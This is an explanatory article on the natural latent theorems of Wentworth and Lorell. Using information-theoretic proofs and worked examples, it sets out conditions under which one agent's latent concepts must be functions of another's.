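# When Two Minds Must Share a Concept: Uniqueness and Translation Theorems for Natural Latents

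## When can one agent's concepts be expressed in another's?

The natural latent theorems are a small group of results in probability theory about hidden variables, or latents. A latent is something an agent adds to its picture of the world to make sense of what it observes, like the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. The theorems apply to two agents who make the same predictions about some part of the world but explain it in different ways. They give conditions under which a latent in one agent's explanation must be a function of the latents in the other's. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, worked them out between 2023 and 2025. The theorems bear on the old question of whether two minds that expect to see the same things must also share concepts.

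### Same predictions, different insides

In general, one agent's concepts need not be expressible in another's. The usual reference is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) describes "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways", meaning theories that agree on every observation but differ in their underlying structure. More data would not separate them because, as Bergström explains in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, Quine meant all possible observations, including those nobody has made.

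Some such rivals are only apparent. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook produces a text that contradicts the original but makes the same predictions. Quine thought that only the terminology had changed in this example. A real rival could not be turned back into the original theory by reinterpreting its predicates, and Quine considered it "an open question" whether our whole system of the world has rivals of that kind. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved that they exist for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list.

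(A note on words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* keeps this thesis, the underdetermination of theory, apart from Quine's "indeterminacy of translation", which is the claim that there can be several equally correct ways to translate a language. Wentworth and Lorell write "indeterminacy" but cite the 1975 paper, so they mean underdetermination.)

Yet different minds do seem to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding things a word could refer to before they hear it. They also cite the human-readable structure that researchers find inside neural networks, and engineers' success in merging different networks into one. Einstein described a similar tension in physics in a 1918 address that Bergström quotes. He granted that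 in theory any number of systems might be equally well justified, but insisted that in practice the phenomena determine only one.

None of that is a guarantee, and some evidence from neural networks points the other way. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. Each model turns an input into a vector, holds another vector for every possible output, and computes its probabilities from how well the input's vector lines up with each output's. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map carries one model's internal vectors onto the other's. If the probabilities are only very close, this conclusion no longer follows. The proof rearranges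 the output vectors, moves the clusters of inputs with them, and then makes the output vectors longer and longer. Both models become nearly certain of the same answers, so the gap between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their internal vectors don't change and no linear map connects them. The researchers also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and found that some with similarly good performance had substantially different internal representations.

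How bad this is depends on what counts as a translation. Nielsen and colleagues plot an example of the construction in which a nonlinear map still links the two sets of vectors. Such a pair could count as translatable for Wentworth and Lorell, who accept any function from one agent's variable to the other's, as long as the first variable contains the information needed to compute the second.

### Alice, Bob and a container of gas

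Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning they hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. Each has a generative model, a probability distribution over both the things it observes and the latents it has added. Wentworth and Lorell put almost no restrictions on each model's internal structure.

Suppose a sealed container of gas has settled to equilibrium, and we pick two small chunks of it some distance apart. $X_1$ is the complete microscopic state of the left chunk, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule in it, and $X_2$ is the same for the right chunk. These states are the observables, which here means parts of the data that both agents predict, even though nobody could measure them in practice. The two chunks carry information about each other, because if the molecules on the left are moving fast, those on the right probably are too.

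Alice explains this with a latent $\Lambda^A$, the temperature. Bob may have no such notion. He might keep track, as in an example from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), of the entire motion of the gas lying between the two chunks. That is a monstrous variable, and it explains the connection between the chunks just as well. Somebody who could look inside Bob's model would find the temperature in there, since the energies of all those molecules determine it. Going the other way is hopeless, because the temperature leaves the individual molecules almost entirely open. So translation has a direction, and Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's without the reverse holding. (Quine's test has the same feature. Johannesson shows that one theory can be reconcilable with another by reinterpretation when the second is not reconcilable with the first.)

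Bob's variable clearly contains the temperature here, because the example specifies what his variable is. Alice's problem is harder because she wants to establish that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing what his is.

### Four quantities, all in bits

The theory uses four quantities from information theory to quantify "nearly a function of" and "nearly independent". To illustrate them with a simplified version of the gas, suppose someone set a thermostat to one of eight equally likely temperatures (15, 25, 35 and so on up to 85 °C) and then left the gas to settle.

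**Entropy** measures uncertainty about a variable, roughly as the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the variable down:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

Eight equally likely temperatures give 3 bits.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who already knows $X$:

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2 P(y\mid x).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is zero exactly when $X$ determines $Y$. Suppose the state of the left chunk of the toy gas determines the temperature 90% of the time and leaves two neighbouring temperatures equally likely the other 10%. Then $H(T\mid X_1) = 0.9\times 0 + 0.1\times 1 = 0.1$ bits. In the theory, "approximately determined" means that this entropy is small. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (July 2024), Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether low conditional entropy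 also means that some function of $X$ equals $Y$ with high probability. It does, because if $H(Y\mid X)=h$, the best guess of $Y$ from $X$ is right with probability at least $2^{-h}$. For 0.1 bits this lower bound is about 93%, and in the toy gas the best guess is right 95% of the time.

**Conditional mutual information** is the information that two variables still carry about each other once a third is known:

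$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. In the toy gas, the two chunks share information only through the temperature, so this quantity is zero when $Z$ is the temperature.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one distribution $Q$ stands in for another, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

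One can read the KL divergence as the extra bits per observation needed to record data from $P$ in a code designed for $Q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence to measure the error in every condition. They compute the divergence between the true distribution and the one that would hold if the condition were exactly true. For the two conditions they need, this divergence reduces to one of the simpler quantities.

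### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

*Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent over the observables $X=(X_1,X_2)$ as a rule $P[\Lambda\mid X]$ that gives a distribution for $\Lambda$ for each value of $X$. For the average energy of the gas, the rule is deterministic, because each microscopic state has only one average energy. For the unknown bias of a die, the rule takes a record of rolls to the posterior distribution of the bias. Together with the distribution of the observables, the rule determines the joint distribution of the latent and the observables.

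A latent is a **mediator** if the observables are independent of each other given it. Its mediation error is

$$\varepsilon_{med} = I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda),$$

the information that the two chunks still carry about each other after one has learned the latent. This agrees with the KL recipe. The comparison distribution is $P[\Lambda]P[X_1\mid\Lambda]P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$, and dividing the true distribution by it leaves the ratio $P[x_1,x_2\mid\lambda]\,/\,(P[x_1\mid\lambda]P[x_2\mid\lambda])$, whose average logarithm is the conditional mutual information.

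A latent is a **redund** if each observable alone is enough to work it out, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)$ and also $\Lambda=f_2(X_2)$. Its redundancy error is the larger of the two leftover uncertainties:

$$\varepsilon_{red} = \max\big(H(\Lambda\mid X_1),\,H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\big).$$

To apply the KL recipe here, we can take two copies of the latent and test whether they are independent given $X_1$. Under the true distribution, the copies always match. The comparison distribution draws each copy separately from $P[\Lambda\mid X_1]$, so its copies always match only if $X_1$ determines $\Lambda$. The true probability of a matching pair is $1/P[\lambda\mid x_1]$ times the comparison probability, and the average logarithm of that factor, which is the KL divergence, equals $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$.

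A **natural latent** is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund, either exactly or up to the errors $\varepsilon_{med}$ and $\varepsilon_{red}$. A mediator must contain at least everything the chunks share, while a redund can contain only what each chunk has in full. The toy gas illustrates both ways a latent can fail to be natural. In the table, each chunk determines the temperature exactly.

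| Latent | $\varepsilon_{med}$ (bits) | $\varepsilon_{red}$ (bits) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3 | 0 | redund only |
| Whether the temperature is above 50 °C | 2 | 0 | redund only |
| The temperature | 0 | 0 | natural latent |
| The temperature plus an unrelated die roll | 0 | 2.58 | mediator only |
| The complete state of the left chunk | 0 | $H(X_1)-3$, which is enormous | mediator only |

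The 50 °C bit is easy to read off either chunk, but it leaves four possible temperatures, so the chunks still share the two bits needed to tell them apart. The complete state of the left chunk, in the last row, meets the definition of a mediator trivially. Once that state is known, there is nothing more to learn about the left chunk, so it is independent of the right one. An agent that remembers one chunk and predicts the other from it therefore has a mediator, even if it has no concept of a hidden cause.

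With the blurrier chunks of the earlier example, temperature is no longer a perfect redund. Its mediation error stays at zero and its redundancy error rises to 0.1 bits. Real gases are approximate in both respects, since separated chunks are not quite independent given the temperature either. (Temperature alone is enough here because the volume and the amount of gas are fixed. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses the pair of pressure and temperature.)

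The coarseness of the eight settings matters because the natural latent is the temperature only to a reasonable precision. Suppose Alice replaced the temperature with the exact combined energy of the two chunks. This would fail both conditions, even though it sounds like a more precise version of the same concept. One chunk would no longer determine the latent, because the exact energy of the other chunk would be missing. And anyone who knew the exact total and the state of the left chunk could get the exact energy of the right chunk by subtraction, so learning the latent would *create* a dependence between the chunks. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the same problem with dice, where the average frequencies over a long run of rolls, together with all the rolls but one, determine the last roll.

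These definitions took about two years to reach this form. The December 2023 mathematics used a looser redundancy condition, under which each observable alone had to give as much information about the latent as both together, but did not have to determine its value. The temperature plus a die roll passes that test, and so does the temperature plus next week's rainfall, so these noisy (*stochastic*) natural latents were not unique. A proof added in June 2024 showed that two of them approximately match if the observables approximately determine both. The July 2024 post assumed determinism from the start, which made the proofs shorter and the error bounds better. A paper from about the same period for the proceedings of ILLIAD still used the noisy kind. The forum post accompanying the September 2025 paper calls that earlier attempt "mediocre" and presents the new paper, built on deterministic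 latents, as an overhaul. The authors believed at the time that an August 2025 proof showed they lost no generality by assuming determinism, but an update to the post reports that the proof had a fatal flaw, so the noisy case is open again.

### What the two agents must agree on

The theorems rest on three assumptions about Alice and Bob.

The two agents assign the same probabilities to the observables. In symbols, $P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]$ for every joint state $x$ of the two chunks, including unlikely ones, where $M^A$ and $M^B$ are the agents' models. Wentworth and Lorell call this Agreement on Observables. It is plausible when both agents have learned from plenty of data. Alice's model does not contain Bob's latent, and Bob's does not contain Alice's, so "her latent is a function of his" is undefined until both latents are in one joint distribution. Given agreement, we can construct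 one by drawing the observables from the shared distribution and then drawing each latent by its own rule. If Alice's latent is an exact function of the observables, there is only one such joint distribution.

Alice and Bob accept a common division of the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. Changing the division can change which latents are natural. If we divide the same ideal gas into all the positions and all the velocities, the temperature is no longer natural. In a fixed container the positions give no information about it, so its redundancy error is the full 3 bits. The positions and velocities are independent, so the natural latent over this division is a constant. Alice and Bob could therefore hold identical beliefs about every molecule and still get different natural latents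 if they divided the gas differently. In a review under *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader complains that Wentworth's posts leave it unclear how to pick such variables out of a general stream of data, but says this is fine for now.

Both $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ are mediators, meaning that each accounts for all the dependence between the parts, exactly or up to a small $\varepsilon_{med}$. A person building a generative model would normally aim for this. The condition is weaker than it may seem, because Bob's latent need not be small, sensible or easy to compute, and it may carry any amount of irrelevant information. But the condition does exclude some latents, such as the 50 °C bit. If that were Bob's only latent, no function of it could return Alice's temperature.

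The agents may disagree about anything else. They may observe more than $X_1$ and $X_2$, so Alice may expect the container to leak next year while Bob does not. Their latents may have different numbers of possible values and belong to different theories of what a gas is. Alice's guarantee must hold for every mediator Bob could be using, from the temperature to the complete state of one chunk, and the latents that provide this guarantee are exactly the natural ones.

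## Why must two natural latents over the same observables match?

Alice wants to know that her latent is a function of Bob's, even though Bob's could be almost anything. She needs a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call Mediator Determines Redund.

**Theorem 1.** Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redund over the same observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. Then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. If the two conditions hold only approximately, then

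$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{med}+2\,\varepsilon_{red},$$

where $\varepsilon_{med}$ is the mediation error of $\Lambda$ and $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the redundancy error of $\Lambda'$.

Neither latent has to be natural. That two natural latents must match follows from applying the theorem twice, once in each direction.

### Two chunks that always agree

Intuitively, information can only get from one chunk of gas to the other through the mediator. Both chunks contain the redund, so the redund must have gone through the mediator too. "Gone through" is a metaphor, since Bob's mediator might be the complete state of the left chunk, and nothing travels through that. In the exact case, a short argument reaches the same conclusion without the metaphor.

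Bob's latent is a mediator, so once it is fixed at some value $\lambda$, the left chunk is drawn from $P[X_1\mid\lambda]$ and the right chunk is drawn independently from $P[X_2\mid\lambda]$. Alice's latent, the temperature, is a redund, so she can measure it from either chunk, using thermometers $f_1$ and $f_2$ that always agree. If the left chunk could read either 25 °C or 35 °C given $\lambda$, then so could the right one, and because the draws are independent, the two readings would sometimes differ. Only one reading is therefore possible for each $\lambda$, so the temperature is a function of Bob's latent.

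The argument also shows how to compute that function. Given Bob's value $\lambda$, we can use his model to generate a left chunk compatible with it, then read Alice's thermometer on that chunk. Every compatible chunk gives the same reading. Bob needs no notion of temperature, but someone must be able to run his model with the latent set to a chosen value, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

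### The proof, with errors

The approximate version needs the quantities from the previous section. Start with the uncertainty about the redund that remains once we know the mediator, and split it according to whether $X_1$ would remove it:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1).$$

This is the definition of conditional mutual information, rearranged. The second term is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$, because knowing $\Lambda$ as well as $X_1$ cannot increase the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$.

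The first term is what $X_1$ still tells us about the redund after we have learned the mediator. It is at most what $X_1$ tells us about the redund and $X_2$ together, and the chain rule splits that larger quantity in two:

$$I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;I(\Lambda',X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)\;=\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2).$$

The first piece on the right is the mediation error. The last piece is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_2)$, since $X_1$ cannot supply more information about the redund than there is uncertainty left to remove, and this in turn is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$. Adding everything up,

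$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{med}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}.$$

The middle expression is better when the two observables are unequal. If the left chunk determines the temperature exactly and the right one does so only approximately, the middle expression counts that error only once.

When the proof introduces $X_2$, it drops the term $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda,\Lambda')$, the dependence that remains between the observables given both latents. Suppose a lorry shakes both chunks of gas and Bob's latent omits the shaking. This raises his mediation error, and therefore the bound, even though the shaking may be irrelevant to whether his latent contains the temperature.

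The inequality is older than natural latents. Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Conditionally independent random variables*, study when one can extract a common part from two correlated sources. They quote as well known that

$$H(\gamma)\le H(\gamma\mid\alpha)+H(\gamma\mid\beta)+I(\alpha:\beta)$$

for any three variables, and then they add a fourth variable as a condition in every term. If $\gamma$ is the redund, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the observables and the fourth variable is the mediator, we have the bound above. The novelty in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is mostly in the reading of it, with the redund in one agent's model and the mediator in another's.

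Theorem 1 also holds for more than two observables, and any two of them are enough to run the proof. One is too few. Any latent at all, even a constant, trivially mediates a single observable, so mediation would no longer force Bob to include anything. Extra observables do no harm, because the mediation error for the whole collection is at least as large as the error for any pair in it. (Wentworth and Lorell remark, in an example about a die, that their proven bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. The same remark appears in Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version, whose looser redundancy condition involved every observable, and it looks like a leftover. It isn't true of the deterministic theorem.)

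### The same proof in diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell's own proof uses diagrams instead of entropies. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that represents a way of writing the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given the variables that point to it. The diagram $X_1\leftarrow\Lambda\rightarrow X_2$ represents $P[\Lambda]\,P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$, so a distribution that fits it satisfies mediation. Redundancy becomes $\Lambda'\leftarrow X_1\rightarrow\Lambda'$, with the same variable at both ends, as with the two matching copies in the previous section. As before, the error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product.

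With two observables, the proof starts from the mediation diagram. Hang one copy of the redund from $X_1$ and another from $X_2$, which gives

$$\Lambda'\leftarrow X_1\leftarrow\Lambda\rightarrow X_2\rightarrow\Lambda'.$$

Then remove $X_1$ and $X_2$. What remains is $\Lambda'\leftarrow\Lambda\rightarrow\Lambda'$, and the error of that diagram is $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$.

Adding the copies relies on the "dangly bit lemma". If $H(Y\mid X)\le\varepsilon$, then adding a copy of $Y$ as a child of $X$ to any diagram containing $X$ raises the diagram's error by at most $\varepsilon$. The exact increase is $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, where $Z$ is everything else in the diagram. This is at most $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Each of the two copies therefore adds at most $\varepsilon_{red}$ to the $\varepsilon_{med}$ that the diagram started with.

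Removing the observables doesn't increase the error, because dropping variables from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. In the long chain, the two end copies are independent given $\Lambda$, so the shortened comparison distribution has the form we want. But its factors come from the chain, whereas the error of the final diagram uses the true distribution's own factors. The factorization transfer rule shows that this difference doesn't increase the error. If some distribution $Q$ fits a diagram exactly, and the true distribution $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q$, then $P$ fits the diagram to within $\varepsilon$. The forum post *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* illustrates this with dice. Suppose $Q$ treats the rolls as fair and independent, while the real die is slightly biased and its rolls are weakly correlated. If $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the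 true distribution, the real rolls are within $\varepsilon$ of being independent. The bias doesn't add to this error, because a product built from the real die's own frequencies fits at least as well as one built from fair frequencies.

Factorization transfer also yields the bookkeeping rule, which covers routine steps such as adding an arrow. If every distribution that fits one diagram exactly also fits a second, then any distribution's error on the second is no larger than its error on the first. The 2023 post had listed several such steps separately. One of them, about reordering variables that are all joined to each other, is false in general, though it holds when no arrows enter the group from outside. A later edit points to the single rule, which requires checking the implication each time.

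Wentworth and Lorell's appendix has one more rule, the Frankenstein rule, for combining two diagrams over the same variables. It applies when we can order the variables so that no arrow in either diagram points backwards. We can then take each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram, and the new diagram's error is at most the sum of the two errors. The two-observable proof above doesn't need this rule. It mattered more in the 2023 proof, which used the looser redundancy condition and so had to combine a separate diagram for each observable into one.

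That older proof also needed a third premise, that the two latents are independent given the observables. In the March 2025 version, the bound for two observables is twice the sum of three errors. The conclusion is also weaker, because the mediator contains all the redund's information about the observables but need not determine the redund itself.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it from both sides.

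Let $\Lambda$ be a natural latent. Since $\Lambda$ is a redund, every other mediator determines it, which makes it the **smallest mediator**. Whether Bob tracks the entire motion of the gas between the chunks, the temperature together with a die roll, or every molecule on the left, the temperature is a function of what he tracks.

Since $\Lambda$ is a mediator, it determines any other redund, which makes a natural latent the **largest redund**. For example, the bit for "above 50 °C" is a function of the temperature, and so is anything else you can read off either chunk alone.

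In the exact case, the entropies follow the same ordering. Either observable alone determines a redund, so a redund's entropy is at most $I(X_1;X_2)$, the information the observables share. A mediator accounts for all of that information, so its entropy is at least $I(X_1;X_2)$. A natural latent is both, so its entropy is exactly $I(X_1;X_2)$, which is 3 bits in the toy gas with its eight thermostat settings.

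If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic, meaning that their values correspond one to one. The latents can still label those values differently. Alice might use Celsius and Bob Fahrenheit, or Bob might number the eight settings in a different order. These differences are as harmless as swapping "electron" and "molecule" in Quine's textbook. When the conditions hold with small errors, the latents are approximately isomorphic, and each leaves only a few bits of uncertainty about the other.

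One can prove uniqueness without mentioning redundancy. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, another forum post, defines a minimal mediator as a mediator that every other mediator approximately determines. Any two minimal mediators approximately determine each other, because each is minimal and the other is a mediator. But Alice couldn't check this definition directly, because it refers to every possible mediator. Theorem 1 replaces it with two conditions that she can check inside her own model.

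### An example with three coin flips

The smallest interesting case has three fair, independent bits. Call them $c$, $a$ and $b$, and let

$$X_1=(c,a),\qquad X_2=(c,b).$$

Both observables contain the bit $c$, only the first contains $a$, and only the second contains $b$. Alice's latent is $c$, which is natural with no error because either observable reveals it and the two observables are independent given $c$.

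What can Bob's latent be? For any latent $\Lambda^B$ over these observables, the chain rule gives

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)=H(c\mid\Lambda^B)+I(a;b\mid c,\Lambda^B).$$

The left side is Bob's mediation error. The first term on the right is the part of $c$ that his latent leaves out, and the second is any dependence his latent creates between the private bits. His latent is an exact mediator only if both terms are zero.

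| Bob's latent | Left out of $c$ (bits) | Connection created between $a$ and $b$ (bits) | $\varepsilon_{med}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ and $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$, $a$, $b$ and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, and whether $c$ equals $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$, and whether $a$ equals $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of $c$ that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
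| A constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So Bob may add either private bit, or both, or noise from outside. He may not add the comparison of $a$ with $b$ on its own, because anyone who knew it could get $b$ from $a$, and the observables would be dependent again. That latent fails as a mediator even though it still contains $c$. The last two latents in the table fail because they leave out information about $c$, and their mediation error equals the amount left out. By Theorem 1 with $\varepsilon_{red}=0$, Bob can never leave out more of $c$ than his mediation error.

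The fourth row shows how a concept in another mind can be hard to find. Bob records $a$ and whether $c$ equals $a$. Each of these is independent of $c$, so searching his model one variable at a time for a correlation with Alice's bit would find nothing, even though the two together determine it. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not that any single component of his latent resembles hers.

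In this example the only redunds are $c$, its negation and constants. The first two are the natural latents, and they differ by a relabelling.

### Why it doesn't matter how we join the models

The uncertainty $H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)$ is defined only when both latents share a joint distribution. If Alice's latent is an exact function of the observables, there is only one such distribution. But an approximate redund may keep a little noise. Then, as Wentworth and Lorell noted in March 2025, the two models may not determine how the latents interact once $X$ is known, so many joint distributions are possible.

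The choice of latent can matter a lot when the latent is far from being a redund. Makarychev and Makarychev build a pair of correlated bits from two independent fair coins, $U$ and $V$. If the coins match, both observables copy them. If the coins differ, the observables are 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each, and 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each. Given $U$ alone, the two observables are independent, and each equals $U$ three quarters of the time. The same is true of $V$, so both coins are exact mediators.

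The two coins also have the same distribution given the observables. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both follow this distribution. If we join the models the way Makarychev and Makarychev built the pair, Alice has $U$ and Bob has $V$, and the two latents are independent. If each agent instead draws a latent separately after seeing the observables, the latents match 70% of the time. We can also give both agents the same coin, so that their latents always match. All three joint distributions are consistent with both models.

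Theorem 1 holds for every such joint distribution. Written out for Alice and Bob, the bound is

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\;\le\;\underbrace{I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)}_{\text{Bob's model}}+\underbrace{H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)}_{\text{Alice's model}}.$$

Each term on the right involves only one agent's latent, so joining the models differently cannot change it. The proof uses quantities that depend on both latents, such as $H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B,X_1)$, but replaces each with a larger quantity that doesn't. In the coin example, each observable leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so the bound is 1.62 bits, which exceeds the latent's total entropy of 1 bit. The bound has to be at least 1 bit because the latents are independent in one of the three arrangements. But when the redundancy errors are small, the latents must nearly match however the models are joined.

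So Alice and Bob could also work out the bound without showing each other their latents. Bob computes his mediation error, Alice computes her two redundancy errors, and they add the three numbers.

### Which conditions each direction needs

Only two of the four possible conditions appear in that formula. Alice's latent must be a redund and Bob's must be a mediator. This direction of translation doesn't depend on whether Alice's latent is also a mediator or Bob's is also a redund.

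| Translation | Alice's latent must be | Bob's latent must be | Uncertainty left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's latent from Bob's | a redund | a mediator | $\varepsilon_{med}^{B}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}^{A}$ |
| Bob's latent from Alice's | a mediator | a redund | $\varepsilon_{med}^{A}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}^{B}$ |

Alice could therefore use the 50 °C bit, which isn't natural, and it would still be a function of every mediator Bob might have. A constant would be safer still, and useless. The reason to want mediation on her side as well is that it makes her latent carry everything the two chunks share, so that she isn't buying the guarantee by having less to translate. (Whether a mediator could have the same guarantee without being a redund is the converse question, which has its own theorem.)

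The two rows also differ in what Alice can check. In the first, she can verify from her own model that her latent is redundant, but she has to assume, or rely on Bob's report, that his latent explains the dependence between the chunks. The second row requires Bob's latent to be redundant, which is much more to ask of an unfamiliar mind because it limits what his latent may contain. Alice can't recover a die roll that Bob's latent includes alongside the temperature, and she can recover almost nothing if his latent is the complete state of the left chunk. If her temperature is an exact mediator, she can always recover any part of Bob's latent that he could have read off either chunk alone.

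## How close is the match in practice?

Theorem 1 guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most $\varepsilon_{med}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. How useful this bound is depends on how large the errors are in real cases, and on how much a tenth of a bit (or eighty bits) of uncertainty matters to someone trying to infer Alice's latent from Bob's.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

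Wentworth and Lorell work through one case in full. A coin has an unknown bias, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The first 1,000 flips are $X_1$ and the next 1,000 are $X_2$. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch, which for heads and tails is the side that came up more often. Bob's latent is the exact bias.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so Bob's mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so one of Alice's redundancy errors is zero too. What remains is how well the second batch predicts the median of the first. With $n=1000$, and with $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the numbers of heads, the chance of each count in the first batch given the second is

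$$P[N_1\mid N_2]=\binom{n}{N_1}\,\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{N_1+N_2}(1-\theta)^{2n-N_1-N_2}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{N_2}(1-\theta)^{n-N_2}\,d\theta}.$$

Summing this over the values of $N_1$ on either side of 500 gives the probability of each median, and so the median's entropy for each $N_2$. If the second batch has 700 heads, there is practically no uncertainty about the first batch's median. The entropy is about 0.1 bits with 550 heads, about 0.7 with 520, and a full bit with 500. Under this prior, all counts from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, and the average entropy is 0.058 bits.

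A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These coins make up about 6% of the prior, and each has roughly one bit of uncertainty about its median, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

So $\varepsilon_{red}\approx0.058$ and the bound is about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty about the median given the exact bias is even lower, about 0.041 bits. Someone who has seen only the second batch is about $\sqrt2$ times as uncertain as someone who knows the bias, because they have to allow for chance in both batches rather than just the first.

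These numbers are averages that depend on the prior. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the median is practically certain, but for a fair coin, Bob's latent doesn't help predict it. If Alice and Bob had started out sure that the bias was between 0.4 and 0.6, coins with an uncertain median would be five times as common, and the redundancy error would rise to about 0.29 bits. Halving the error takes four times as many flips.

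### Can the true uncertainty be as large as the bound?

In the coin example the bound was somewhat pessimistic. It isn't always. Let $X_1$ be a fair random bit and let $X_2$ be a copy of it that comes out wrong 1% of the time. Alice's latent is the bit in $X_1$. The first observable determines it, and the second leaves

$$0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}+0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx0.081\text{ bits.}$$

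Bob uses $X_2$ as his latent, which is trivially a mediator. With the two redundancy errors tracked separately, the bound on the uncertainty about Alice's bit given Bob's latent is 0.081 bits. The true uncertainty is also 0.081 bits, because $X_2$ contains the noisy copy. If Bob used $X_1$ instead, there would be no uncertainty, but Alice doesn't know which he uses.

Choosing a different latent doesn't help her either, for a reason given in a comment by the AI model Claude Opus 5 under Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). The four possible pairs of bits form a square, with $X_1$ giving the row and $X_2$ the column. Whenever a latent takes different values on two neighbouring cells, someone who sees only their shared row or column is left unsure of its value, which adds half of 0.081 bits to the sum of the two redundancy errors. A latent that isn't constant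 must change at least twice on the way round the square. So for every non-constant latent computed from the two bits, the two errors add up to at least 0.081 bits.

The full factor of two in the general bound can be reached when both observables are noisy, rather than only one as in the previous example. Suppose both observables normally contain the same fair bit, but each has a 1% chance of losing its copy, never both at once. Alice's latent is the bit, with a redundancy error of 0.01 bits for each observable. Bob's latent records the bit when both copies survive, and otherwise records only which copy was lost. This is an exact mediator, because once Bob knows which copy was lost, that observable provides no further information. But his latent lacks the bit 2% of the time, so it leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, exactly $2\,\varepsilon_{red}$.

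The coefficient on the mediation error can't be any smaller either. In the earlier example with three coin flips, a constant latent had a mediation error of one bit and left out one bit of Alice's latent. Any improvement on Theorem 1 would therefore need further assumptions about the agents or their data.

### From bits to wrong guesses

A more familiar measure of a translation is how often it would be wrong. Suppose someone who knows both models sees Bob's latent and names the most probable value of Alice's. The chance of a mistake is at most half the conditional entropy in bits:

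$$P(\text{wrong guess})\le\tfrac12\,H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B).$$

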